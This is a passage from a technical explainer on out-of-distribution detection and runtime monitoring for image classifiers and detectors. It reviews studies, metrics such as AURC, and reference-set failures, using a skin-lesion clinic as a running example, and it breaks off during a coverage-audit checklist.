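Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the error-based target a formal definition. If f(x) is the classifier's answer for image x and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the classifier's *scope* is

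D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

"Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need" defines a classifier's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly. Any other input is *out-of-model-scope*, and a perfect monitor rejects exactly those inputs. Two classifiers trained on the same images can have different scopes, whereas the usual definition of OOD depends only on the data.

One paper argues that OOD detection is a vaguely defined stand-in for flagging likely errors. Brightening CIFAR-10 test images to the second level of the paper's scale reduced a ResNet-34's accuracy by about 13%, but the model still classified more than 80% of them correctly. The definition of OOD doesn't settle whether these images qualify.

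Their first experiment measured how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch, which they could simulate because they knew where each image came from. They paired each of three ID datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained test images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained *adversarial* images, which are subtly changed to make a network fail. Testing two networks on each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

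The perfect detector's median recall (the share of errors it caught) was below 93% for new classes. Recall was lower for altered and adversarial images, where the detector also rejected many correct answers.

These percentages depend on how common OOD images are. If half of all images show new classes and the classifier gets 5% of the rest wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the errors. If only one image in ten shows a new class, the detector catches 69%. A clinic that rarely sees new diseases should therefore expect an OOD detector to catch a smaller share of errors than it does on a benchmark with many OOD images.

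Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis score, the energy score and the top probability, and found that their ranking differed between the two tasks. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features, had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. They gave the other five monitors the threshold that best balanced recall against precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Engineers wouldn't know that threshold in advance, so the comparison shows those five at their best.

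The choice of target also affects which images belong in the reference set. If the aim is to catch errors, training images that the classifier gets wrong are poor examples of normal input. The ResNet-34 misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but such images are often outliers that enlarge the boxes. Leaving them out raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77 and left its precision at about 0.68.

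### Risk and coverage

*Selective classification* is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Such a system has a confidence score g(x) and answers only if the score reaches a threshold τ. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, describe its performance by two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of images the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers:

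selective risk(τ) = number of wrong answers with g(x) ≥ τ / number of answers with g(x) ≥ τ

In the example of 1,000 images, the perfect OOD detector gives a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 4.4%.

A stricter threshold usually lowers both coverage and selective risk. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to 2010 work by El-Yaniv and colleagues. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

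Suppose five answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accepting the top one, two, three, four and all five gives selective risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, an average of 0.20. The best order puts both wrong answers last and averages 0.13.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, proposed AURC as the main measure for any method meant to catch a classifier's failures. They pointed out that most papers on OOD detection give catching failures as their purpose but test only whether the detector can separate two datasets. Under that test, a detector gets credit for accepting an in-distribution photo of a mole even if the classifier misdiagnoses it.

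The comparison included methods from OOD detection and methods designed to predict errors or measure uncertainty. None beat the top softmax probability across the full range of failures. The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer.

| Test images | Top probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes: tissue from a new hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| Known classes: unseen subtypes (BREEDS) | 105 | 159 |
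| Known classes: corrupted CIFAR-100 images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New classes: CIFAR-10 images, CIFAR-100 classifier | 238 | 219 |
| New classes: held-out digits (SVHN) | 147 | 124 |
| New classes: held-out animals (iWildCam) | 267 | 360 |

The Mahalanobis score did worse in all three tests with known classes and better in two of the three with new ones. Jaeger and colleagues argue for judging detectors by the failures they catch, but they still test new classes separately. They left errors on familiar images out of those tests because including them would have obscured how well each method detected the new classes.

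Rounding can also make the top probability look worse at detecting errors than it is. Computers often round the probabilities of very confident answers to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. On BREEDS, using 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers raised the transformer's AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.889 to 0.944.

Traub and colleagues, including Jaeger, have since criticized AURC for penalizing confident errors too heavily. With five answers, an error in the most confident one adds 0.46 to AURC, while an error in the least confident adds only 0.04. The team proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all images, including rejected ones, which lowers the first contribution to 0.20 and leaves the second at 0.04. In the 1,000-image example, this *generalized risk* is 40/1,000, or 4.0%, which is the chance that a patient receives a wrong answer with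 no alarm. Averaging generalized risk instead of selective risk over all thresholds substantially changed the rankings of methods on five of six datasets, so small differences in AURC deserve little weight.

### Combining confidence with distance

A distance score that predicts errors poorly by itself could still add information to the top probability, which reduces all of an image's features to one number. In a transformer with 768 features, a small change in any of 767 independent directions leaves that number almost unchanged.

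Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found that most of what distance scores measure is redundant, because the top probability already reflects how well an image fits its class. Comparing images with the predicted class instead of all training images raised AUROC for predicting errors by 5.6 percentage points, but this gain shrank to about 0.2 points once they combined the distance with the top probability.

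CANARY therefore removes the 512 directions in which features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the input to the 100th nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class, then combines this distance with the top probability. Engineers can set the weight of each measure using ID images alone.

Measured by how far AURC was above its best possible value, CANARY matched or improved on the top probability in 382 of 385 comparisons across five ImageNet networks and many shifts. But the gains can be tiny. For two versions of the same transformer, AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, with the larger gain for the version whose top probability predicted errors less well.

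Another option is to check for unfamiliar inputs and likely errors separately. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if the image passes an OOD threshold and the answer passes a confidence threshold. On the OpenOOD benchmarks, adding an OOD score helped substantially with far-OOD images but only slightly with near-OOD ones. Their main F1 measure, which combines precision and recall, uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images. Two scores can't do worse than one by this measure, because one threshold can be set so low that it never rejects anything. They could do worse in a clinic that has to set both thresholds beforehand.

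### Monitoring an aircraft landing

The next two studies monitor *object detectors*, which locate objects in an image. They test the same disagreement about what to flag, but their numbers may not carry over to classifiers.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They start from the *operational design domain*, the conditions engineers designed the system for. The images that resemble the training data fall inside this domain, and the network gets some of them wrong. Each of their three monitors covers a different danger: conditions outside the design domain, unfamiliar images inside it, and errors on familiar images. They treat even correct answers outside the design domain as out of scope, because the system isn't supposed to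 operate there.

One way to classify monitors is by what they observe. An OOD monitor examines only the input, whereas a monitor that uses the network's features or outputs is an error monitor, because an anomaly in those signals could come from either the image or the way the network processed it. By this rule, most distance-based detectors are error monitors, and a detector with an independent encoder is an OOD monitor.

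The operating-condition monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the limits of a normal approach, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. The OOD monitor flags images with extreme values of brightness, color saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) or edge count. The error monitor draws boxes around the outputs that the network produces for correct detections and flags any output outside them.

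The network made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. The first three columns of numbers below are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
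| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and errors | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasize that the three monitors complement one another and together catch about half of the errors. But together they reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 40% of the errors. The operating-condition and OOD monitors each do only slightly better than random rejection. The error monitor does better but misses four out of five errors.

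A second experiment gave a different result. The researchers added brightness, blur, fog or noise to the same images, which changed the pictures but not the flight data. With mild noise, the OOD monitor caught every error by rejecting 99.8% of the images, even though the network was right on 68% of them. With severe noise, the network made errors in 81.6% of the images. The OOD monitor again caught every error, while the error monitor caught errors in only 4.7% of the images.

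The severe-noise result is the best evidence here for flagging unfamiliar conditions. A monitor that relies on a network's outputs can fail along with the network, but a simple check of the image is unaffected. With mild noise, however, the same check makes the system unusable. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for rare corruptions but conclude that all of these monitors reject too many correct answers for safety-critical systems.

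### Predicting missed pedestrians

Engineers can also train a monitor on examples of a network's mistakes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this for YOLOv8, an object detector they used to find people. They labeled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it. Keeping YOLOv8 frozen, they then trained a small network to recognize unsafe images by comparing YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose encoder that was also frozen.

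Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the images. With a trained monitor, at a threshold chosen for a false alarm rate of 5%, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three OOD detectors, including nearest neighbors, raised the share only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. Their AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was at most 0.543, compared with 0.929 for the trained monitor. People are often missed because they are small or partly hidden, which is common in familiar scenes.

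The share of people found can be misleading because it excludes everyone in the rejected images. A crowded image is more likely to contain at least one missed person, so some of the improvement may come from rejecting crowded images.

The comparison is also unequal because only the new monitor learned from labeled failures. A network trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so the labels alone don't explain the improvement. Adding YOLOv8's features and a conventional output layer raised this to 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training on labeled failures with features that show how YOLOv8 processed the image.

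The advantage nearly disappeared under large shifts. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found an average of 29.1% of the people in six sets of unfamiliar images, including cartoons, tattoos and bad weather. It found 32.8% with nearest neighbors and 34.2% with the trained monitor. Nearest neighbors did better than the trained monitor on sketches and handmade objects. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for new visual domains as well, but its results contradict this.

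### Errors that nobody can collect in advance

Those results point to the main weakness of targeting errors. The skin classifier's developers can collect misdiagnosed melanomas and learn what such mistakes have in common, but they can't do this for a disease they haven't thought of. They can hold back some known diseases to imitate new ones, but these may not resemble the new diseases the classifier later encounters. The error estimate for a new disease is therefore an extrapolation, and if it depends heavily on the classifier's confidence, it may be lowest when the classifier is confidently wrong.

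Supporters of the error-based target accept part of this objection. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images when testing error detectors, which they say researchers rarely do. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) also judge monitors by the errors they catch, but want engineers to test them against every threat that a safety analysis identifies. Such tests would show whether a monitor fails on particular kinds of shift, but only those that someone anticipated.

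Another objection is that a correct answer outside validated conditions may be luck. Suppose a clinic tries a new camera and the classifier gets the first five lesions right. A classifier with a 45% error rate on that camera would still do this about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a 5% error rate with the same confidence, the clinic would need 59 correct answers in a row. Until then, counting alarms on correct answers as false alarms treats the camera as if it had already been shown to be safe.

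This is a good reason to withhold answers until someone tests the camera. Once a large enough test shows an acceptable error rate, the camera becomes part of the validated conditions, and further alarms about it only waste the dermatologist's time.

### Matching the target to the use

The choice of target depends partly on how many referrals a clinic would accept to prevent one error. In the 1,000-image example, sending all 100 unfamiliar images to a dermatologist prevents 30 errors, or one for every 3.3 referrals, if the dermatologist gets them all right. Sending the 900 familiar images as well prevents another 40, or one for every 22.5 referrals. If the clinic would accept ten referrals to prevent one error, flagging every unfamiliar image is a good policy unless the clinic has a better way to find errors, even though the classifier was right on 70 of those 100 images.

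Flagging only new classes suits a classifier that its developers have tested under the full range of conditions in which it will be used, especially when mistakes do little harm. For example, software that sorts photographs of monuments by style could reasonably flag an unknown style but not a change of camera.

Flagging every departure from validated conditions suits systems that have a safe fallback and whose performance someone must vouch for before use. For example, an aircraft's crew can take over a landing, and a manufacturer can require an approved camera. If engineers can write the conditions down, as with flight angles or camera models, a simple rule can check them more reliably than a learned score can.

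Flagging likely errors suits high-volume work where conditions are stable, there are enough labeled mistakes to test the monitor, and there are too few experts to review every unusual image. A clinic that uses one approved dermatoscope is a good example, provided it also has some protection against diseases missing from the training set.

The skin clinic may therefore need more than one kind of alarm, and staff should be able to tell them apart. If the camera caused the alarm, a nurse can retake the picture with the approved camera. If the cause is a new class, such as carcinoma, a better picture won't help. Ferreira and colleagues advise that the response to a new class shouldn't depend on getting a better answer from the same system, so that patient needs a dermatologist.

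## How a reference set fails to represent deployment conditions

Engineers set up a detector with ID images, whatever it is meant to flag, and those images determine what counts as normal even if the detector stores only a threshold rather than feature vectors. Suppose engineers collect 1,000 calibration images from one dermatoscope, find that the classifier's top probability is at least 0.70 for 950 of them, and set the detector to flag every image below 0.70. If a second dermatoscope takes duller pictures and a quarter of them fall below that threshold, the detector will flag them and the clinic will refer those patients to a dermatologist, even if every diagnosis is correct.

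The table lists six common failures. A *miss* is an OOD image that the detector accepts.

| Failure | Example in the skin clinic | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Absent condition | No reference comes from the clinic's new camera | False alarms |
| Rare condition | Only two references show a certain kind of keratosis | False alarms |
| Contaminated or mislabeled references | Some "melanomas" in the training set are carcinomas | Misses |
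| Background tied to a class | Most melanoma pictures contain purple ink | Misses on carcinomas with ink, false alarms on melanomas without it |
| Different preprocessing | The clinic's software resizes images by another method | False alarms on many or all images |
| Gradual change | The dermatoscope's lamp yellows over a year | A slowly rising false alarm rate |

In a nearest-neighbor detector, adding a reference can lower an image's k-th smallest distance or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. With a fixed threshold, leaving out valid references can therefore cause only false alarms, and including invalid ones can cause only misses. The effect is harder to predict for detectors that use class means, because each added reference moves its class mean closer to some images and farther from others.

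### Why small groups set off alarms first

The five stored vectors from the earlier nearest-neighbor example show how a detector can misjudge a rare condition. Suppose the vectors at 0, 5 and 10 degrees are moles and those at 90 and 95 degrees are keratoses. A new keratosis arrives at 92 degrees and a carcinoma at 45. With k = 2, the detector accepts the keratosis and flags the carcinoma. With k = 3, the keratosis scores 1.31 because its third neighbor is a mole, while the carcinoma scores only 0.77, so no threshold can flag the carcinoma without also flagging the keratosis. The same thing can happen to any isolated group with fewer than k references, because the score then measures the gap between that group and the next one. Sun and colleagues used k = 1,000 on ImageNet, about the number of training images per class, so a distinctive kind of photograph within one class could easily have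 fewer than k references.

A smaller k is the simplest fix, but it gives invalid references more influence. If the reference set mistakenly includes carcinomas, k should be larger than their number, so that they alone can't make the detector accept a new carcinoma. It should also be no larger than the smallest group of valid references. With three stray carcinomas and two valid keratoses, no k meets both conditions.

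Engineers could instead set a separate threshold for each predicted class. Moles in the example score below 0.2, while keratoses score up to about 1.4 because their third neighbor is always a mole. Thresholds of 0.2 and 1.4 would accept the new keratosis. The carcinoma at 45 degrees is closer to the average mole, and if the classifier labels it a mole, the 0.2 threshold would catch it. But a carcinoma at 50 degrees is closer to the average keratosis and scores 0.77, well below 1.4, so the detector would accept it. Separate thresholds therefore remove false alarms on keratoses but cause misses among images that the classifier labels as keratoses. They also help only when the rare group is a class. If the group is a camera or a skin type, the software needs a record of the camera or skin type for each image.

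The best remedy is to add reference images from the underrepresented group. One extra keratosis at 100 degrees would lower the new keratosis's score from 1.31 to 0.14 and leave the carcinoma's at 0.77. Thirty extra moles between 0 and 10 degrees would leave the keratosis's score unchanged. If one patient in 100 has the rare lesion, engineers who collect pictures without selecting for it need about 100 to get one useful reference. They also should not raise k in proportion to the number of images, because with ten times as many images in each group and k = 30, the 20 keratoses would again be too few.

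### Known classes under changed conditions

The best-known test of conditions missing from a reference set keeps the classes the same and changes how the images look. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) first measures how well detectors separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from photographs of new classes. It then adds three more sets of images of the known classes to the in-distribution data: ImageNet-C, which contains blur, noise and other corruptions; ImageNet-R, which shows the classes in other styles; and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs. To do well at this task, called *full-spectrum* detection, a detector must accept changed images of known classes, such as a blurry dog, while still rejecting images of new classes.

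The table gives the AUROC of three post hoc detectors on a ResNet-50. SHE compares an image's features with stored templates of ID features.

| Detector | Near-OOD, ordinary test | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, ordinary test | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.723 |
| GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.835 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.909 | 0.830 |

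The near-OOD results are worse than they look, because the ID images in the full-spectrum test include about 45,000 ordinary ones as well as about 50,000 changed ones. AUROC is an average over pairs of one ID and one OOD image, so the figures imply that when the three detectors had to separate new classes from the changed images alone, their AUROC was between about 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing.

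Zhang and colleagues regard alarms on changed images as mistakes, since a person would still recognize the blurry dog and rejecting it wastes a classifier's ability to handle new conditions. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% on the ordinary images to 54.4% on the combined set, which implies about 35% on the changed ones. If the detector is meant to flag likely errors, most of these alarms would be correct. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks with tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans, also rejects the full-spectrum approach. It proposes testing whether detectors can tell changed images of known classes from ordinary ones, instead of treating both as ID.

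MOS, which groups the classes into a hierarchy during training, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. Training the classifier on distorted mixtures of its images (AugMix) raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC from 0.612 to 0.697. Both methods change how the classifier is trained, so neither can be used once its weights are frozen.

Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, use distorted images without retraining the network that supplies the features. Working on product inspection, they change the brightness, contrast or color of a normal image, or replace its background, and subtract the original features from the new ones. The differences show how features react when only the conditions change. If the columns of V are the 32 main directions of these differences and r is a patch's deviation from the expected normal features, the corrected deviation is

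r′ = r − VVᵀr

For example, if the first of two features responds only to lighting, a deviation of (2, 0.3) becomes (0, 0.3).

Cao and colleagues tested this on AeBAD-S, a set of aircraft engine blade photographs in which the background, lighting or viewpoint often differs from that of the 521 normal training images. PatchCore, which recognized defective products on MVTec AD with an AUROC of 0.991, reached only 0.685 on AeBAD-S. Changed conditions explain only part of that gap, because the blades are also a harder subject. Even NFAD had an AUROC of 0.906 on blades photographed under the original conditions. Removing the 32 directions raised the average AUROC of Cao and colleagues' own detector from 0.867 to as much as 0.910. Its final AUROC was 0.956 for new backgrounds, 0.917 for new lighting and 0.860 for new viewpoints, which the artificial changes had not imitated.

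The correction can also erase evidence of defects. On AeBAD-S, the 32 directions contained 42% of the squared deviation of both defective and normal patches, compared with about 4% expected for 32 random directions out of 768. Skin images would pose the same difficulty because color varies with the camera and the lamp, but dermatologists also use it to recognize melanomas.

### Normal regions that clean images lack

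A reference set can have a gap even if it contains no abnormal images. Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Remains Normal?*, noticed that sets of defect-free photographs rarely represent the area right beside a defect. The pixels there look normal, but modern encoders compute a patch's features partly from its surroundings, so the nearby defect changes those features. An anomaly map made by comparing them only with patches from clean images can mark a halo of normal material around the defect as abnormal.

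An experiment on MVTec AD compared two patch memories of equal size. One held only patches from clean images. The other could also hold normal patches from images of defective products, selected using hand-marked outlines of the defects. Both used the same DINOv2 features and the same score, and neither contained patches from the test images. Allowing the extra patches raised AP for defective pixels from 73.3% to 77.0%. Allowing only those within two cells of a defect gave an AP of 76.8%, which is 95% of the gain. The AUROC for recognizing defective images barely changed (0.998 and 0.997), so the missing patches mainly affected how accurately the detector located defects.

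To check whether the extra patches helped only because they contained traces of the defects, the researchers digitally removed the defects from pictures of leather and tile before computing the features. The extra patches still raised AP by 11.7 percentage points for leather and 6.1 for tile. Few such patches are needed, because the thinning procedure tends to keep vectors that are far from the rest. For leather, patches beside defects made up 0.23% of the candidates but 2.68% of the patches kept.

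A factory with no defective examples can simulate how a defect changes the features of nearby normal patches. Chae and colleagues insert an artificial defect into a clean photograph, discard every patch whose pixels changed, and store the neighboring patches with their new features. This raised AP by 2.2 percentage points on MVTec AD, 1.8 on VisA and 1.8 on Real-IAD, a larger set of product photographs. Storing the same patches with their original features gave almost none of the improvement on MVTec AD.

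In the skin clinic, the equivalent would be skin beside a ruler. If the references contain no rulers, the map could highlight the ruler and a band of ordinary skin around it, perhaps including the edge of the mole. A dermatologist might then suspect the lesion. Including some pictures of normal skin next to rulers in the references could prevent this, although nobody has shown that the results for leather and tile carry over to skin.

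### Backgrounds tied to a class

Suppose doctors often draw on the skin around suspicious lesions before photographing them, so that 90 of the 100 melanomas in the reference set are surrounded by purple ink. One feature measures how much a lesion looks like a melanoma, and another is 1 if there is ink and 0 otherwise. The inked melanomas are at (1, 1) and the others at (1, 0), so the class average is (1, 0.9). A new melanoma without ink is 0.9 away from this average, while an inked carcinoma at (0.5, 1) is only 0.51 away. The skewed reference set therefore makes the detector more likely to flag the melanoma by mistake and to fail to flag the carcinoma.

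Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, address this with a method called SPROD, which gives a class several averages:

1. Normalize the feature vectors of the training images and compute the average of each class.
2. Assign every training image to the nearest average. When images of one class are closest to the average of another, treat them as a separate group and compute their own average.
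3. Within each class, reassign the images to the nearest of its averages, then recompute the averages.

The OOD score is the distance to the nearest average. In the ink example, suppose the average mole is at (0.3, 0). The melanomas without ink are closer to it (0.7) than to their own class average (0.9), so SPROD would group them separately, giving melanoma averages at (1, 1) and (1, 0). The new melanoma without ink would then score 0 and the inked carcinoma 0.5, so the carcinoma would correctly score higher. SPROD does not need ink labels to do this, but if all 100 melanomas had ink, it would have no second group to find.

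The experiments used OOD images that share a background or other incidental feature with the training images. In Waterbirds, the classes are land birds and water birds, each usually shown in its own habitat, and the OOD images show habitats without birds. The OOD images for UrbanCars have similar backgrounds or objects but no car. CelebA sorts portraits by hair color, which is linked to gender in the training images, and its OOD images show bald men. Animals MetaCoCo holds out two animal classes that share backgrounds with the others. Spurious ImageNet shows objects such as bird feeders without the birds that usually appear at them. The table gives AUROC.

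| Detector | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.460 | 0.797 | 0.831 |
| Energy | 0.620 | 0.384 | 0.454 | 0.799 | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.578 | 0.629 | 0.584 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.986 | 0.911 | 0.545 | 0.797 | 0.774 |
| SPROD | 0.988 | 0.974 | 0.616 | 0.821 | 0.853 |

On UrbanCars, the AUROCs of the output scores were well below 0.5, meaning that a street with no car usually scored as more in-distribution than a real test image. Distance scores did far better than output scores on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, which have artificially combined backgrounds and only two classes each, but this advantage disappeared on the sets with 24 and 100 classes. SPROD had the highest AUROC on all five sets, but its lead over nearest neighbors on Waterbirds was tiny, and every method did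 poorly on CelebA.

When the share of Waterbirds training images whose background matched their class rose from 50% to 90%, detection generally got worse, especially for output scores. Fine-tuning the network on those images also generally made detection worse, especially for distance scores. A skin classifier trained on the inked pictures may therefore have both a skewed reference set and features that respond too strongly to ink, and better averages correct only the reference set.

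### Wrong references, mismatched pipelines and slow drift

Contamination usually begins with a misdiagnosed image in the training set. A new carcinoma may then closely match a stored carcinoma mislabeled as melanoma and go undetected. Contaminated calibration images also make the detector miss more new diseases, because they raise its threshold above what the engineers intended. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration images are undetected carcinomas and happen to have the highest scores. A threshold that flags the top 50 would flag those 30 and only 20 of the 970 valid images.

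Several methods from product inspection automatically filter out suspicious references. According to Chae and colleagues, SoftPatch removes patches with high outlier scores before building the memory, while InReaCh keeps patches that recur across training images. Such filters can also delete rare but valid references. In the five-vector example, each mole's second-nearest neighbor among the other four stored images is at most 0.17 away, while the distances for the two keratoses are 1.29 and 1.35. A filter that removed the two references with the largest distances would remove both keratoses. An expert has to look at the images to tell mistaken references from rare but valid ones.

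Differences in preprocessing can make every image look OOD. In the satellite study described below, the developers divided pixel values by 3,000 for one network and by 255 for another. An engineer who confused the two would feed the first network values almost 12 times too large. Smaller mismatches, such as a different resizing method, are harder to notice. They can even inflate a detector's test results, because the detector may respond to how someone prepared the OOD images rather than to what is new in them. Zhang and colleagues left two popular OOD sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, out of their benchmark because obvious artifacts in the images made detection trivial.

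Engineers can catch many of these errors by running stored reference images through the clinic's software and checking that each image's feature vector almost exactly matches the one in the reference set.

Gradual change is hard to see in single images. Suppose the scores of ID images follow a Gaussian distribution and the threshold flags the top 5%. If a yellowing lamp raises every score by a tenth of a standard deviation each month, the false alarm rate will be about 15% after six months and 33% after a year, even though each month's images look similar to the previous month's. Deciding when to update the references is a separate problem, because an automatic update could also add images of a new disease to the reference set.

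### Gaps in satellite image collections

Missing conditions are easy to see with satellite images because the gaps appear on a world map. In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) built a detector, TARDIS, and applied it to a network that outlines farm fields. They compared reference patches from the countries in the network's training set with 1,200 patches from random places on land. TARDIS clusters the features of both sets together and labels a cluster OOD if references make up less than 10% of it. A simple classifier trained on these labels then scores new images.

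Under this rule, a condition can count as OOD even though the reference set includes it. For example, a cluster of eight references and 92 new patches would count as OOD because the condition is much more common in deployment than among the references.

TARDIS most often flagged glaciers, polar regions, and deserts in Australia, the Sahara and Patagonia. Ekim and colleagues attribute this to the reference images, which mostly show moderately moist farmland. An alarm in the Sahara does little harm because there are few fields there to outline, but one on a farm at the edge of a desert would matter more. Geographic differences can also be large within one continent. For a land-cover classifier trained on images of western Europe, TARDIS distinguished eastern from western European images with an AUROC of 0.89, although the classes were the same.

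Sampling the same number of images from every country keeps large countries from dominating the reference set, but it doesn't guarantee that the set covers each country's farms across all its climates and seasons. The field-outlining network performed poorly in Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam, even though its dataset includes all three, and TARDIS gave less clear-cut scores there.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a ResNet-18 on aerial photographs from the RESISC45 collection and tested it on the matching classes of another collection, UCMerced. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Detectors that score one image at a time separated the two collections only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.773 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.724 for the top class probability.

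Statistical tests that compared a whole batch of images with the references were generally more effective, and larger batches usually helped. Suppose the new collection raises every score by half a standard deviation. This shift is hard to notice in one image, but the average of 64 independent scores has only an eighth of the standard deviation of a single score, so the same shift moves the average by four of its standard deviations. Engineers can therefore use a batch test to detect that their references no longer match the incoming images, but not to decide which images to reject. The test also doesn't identify the cause, since different collections can vary in several ways at once, as Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge.

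### Separating the scanner from the patient

Medical datasets have the same problem more seriously, because hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes several shifts that can occur together when the hospital changes. *Acquisition shift* is a change in the scanner or its settings, *population shift* is a change in who the patients are, and *prevalence shift* is a change in how common each disease is. *Manifestation shift* is a change in how a disease looks, and *annotation shift* is a change in the rules doctors use to label it.

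Prevalence matters even when every kind of image has enough references. Suppose a detector raises false alarms on 4% of moles and 20% of keratoses. If 5% of lesions are keratoses and the rest are moles, the overall rate is 4.8%. At a clinic for older patients where half the lesions are keratoses, it is 12% with the same camera and detector.

Many comparisons can't separate these causes. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses two collections of chest X-rays that differ in scanner, prevalence and population. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) counts 60 brain scans from sub-Saharan Africa as OOD, and these scans typically have lower image quality and show more advanced disease. If a detector flags them, engineers can't tell whether they need references from more scanners or from sicker patients.

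*CURE-OOD* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the scanner. It divides CT scans of 2,366 patients into ID and OOD groups by recorded settings such as slice thickness, exposure time and tube current. All the patients have head and neck cancer, so any difference the detector finds is less likely to come from a new disease. But the scans date from 2005 to 2017, and the patients may have changed along with the scanners over those years.

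Another way to separate the causes is to change one proportion at a time. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) does this by resampling test sets. In one set of chest X-rays, 60% came from one scanner and 40% from another. The researchers varied this mix in some tests and the share of patients with pneumonia in others.

Some developers want the detector to ignore which scanner produced the image. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes a detector meant to flag other lung diseases and disease elsewhere in the body while tolerating common differences between scans. It tests whether results hold up across scanner manufacturers, contrast use and image reconstruction methods. This goal is sensible if the lung cancer software works well on all those scanners,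 which developers have to establish separately.

Patient groups can also have very different false alarm rates even when their AUROCs are equal. If every score in one group is 0.1 higher than in another, the ranking within each group is unchanged, but more of the first group's images exceed a shared threshold. Having few reference images can raise a group's scores in this way.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 133 diagnostic classifiers on more than 700,000 images from ten datasets. At one hospital, 107 models had significantly different false positive rates for different race groups, with a median gap of 12 false positives per 100 chest X-rays without the finding. At another hospital, 54 models did, with a median gap of 6. The groups did not differ significantly in how well the models ranked their images. These false positives were mistaken diagnoses,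 and no comparable figures are available here to show whether false alarms from OOD detectors also differ by group.

Rare findings in small patient groups are even harder to check. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, recommends reporting how many cases each group contains, how many the classifier misses, how uncertain that figure is, and how the threshold was chosen. Accounting for the threshold reduced the observed misses in some groups, but many remained.

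### A coverage audit

Engineers can look for these gaps before deployment and again when conditions change. An audit of the skin classifier's detector would have six steps:

1. List the conditions in which the clinic will use the software, such as camera, lighting, body site, skin type, age group and software version. File metadata can supply some of these, but staff will have to record others.
2. Count the references in each condition and in important combinations. Three diagnoses, four cameras and six skin types make 72 combinations, so even 10,000 references average only 139 each. For a nearest-neighbor detector, mark every combination with fewer than k references.
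3. Send stored images through the clinic's software and check that their feature vectors match.
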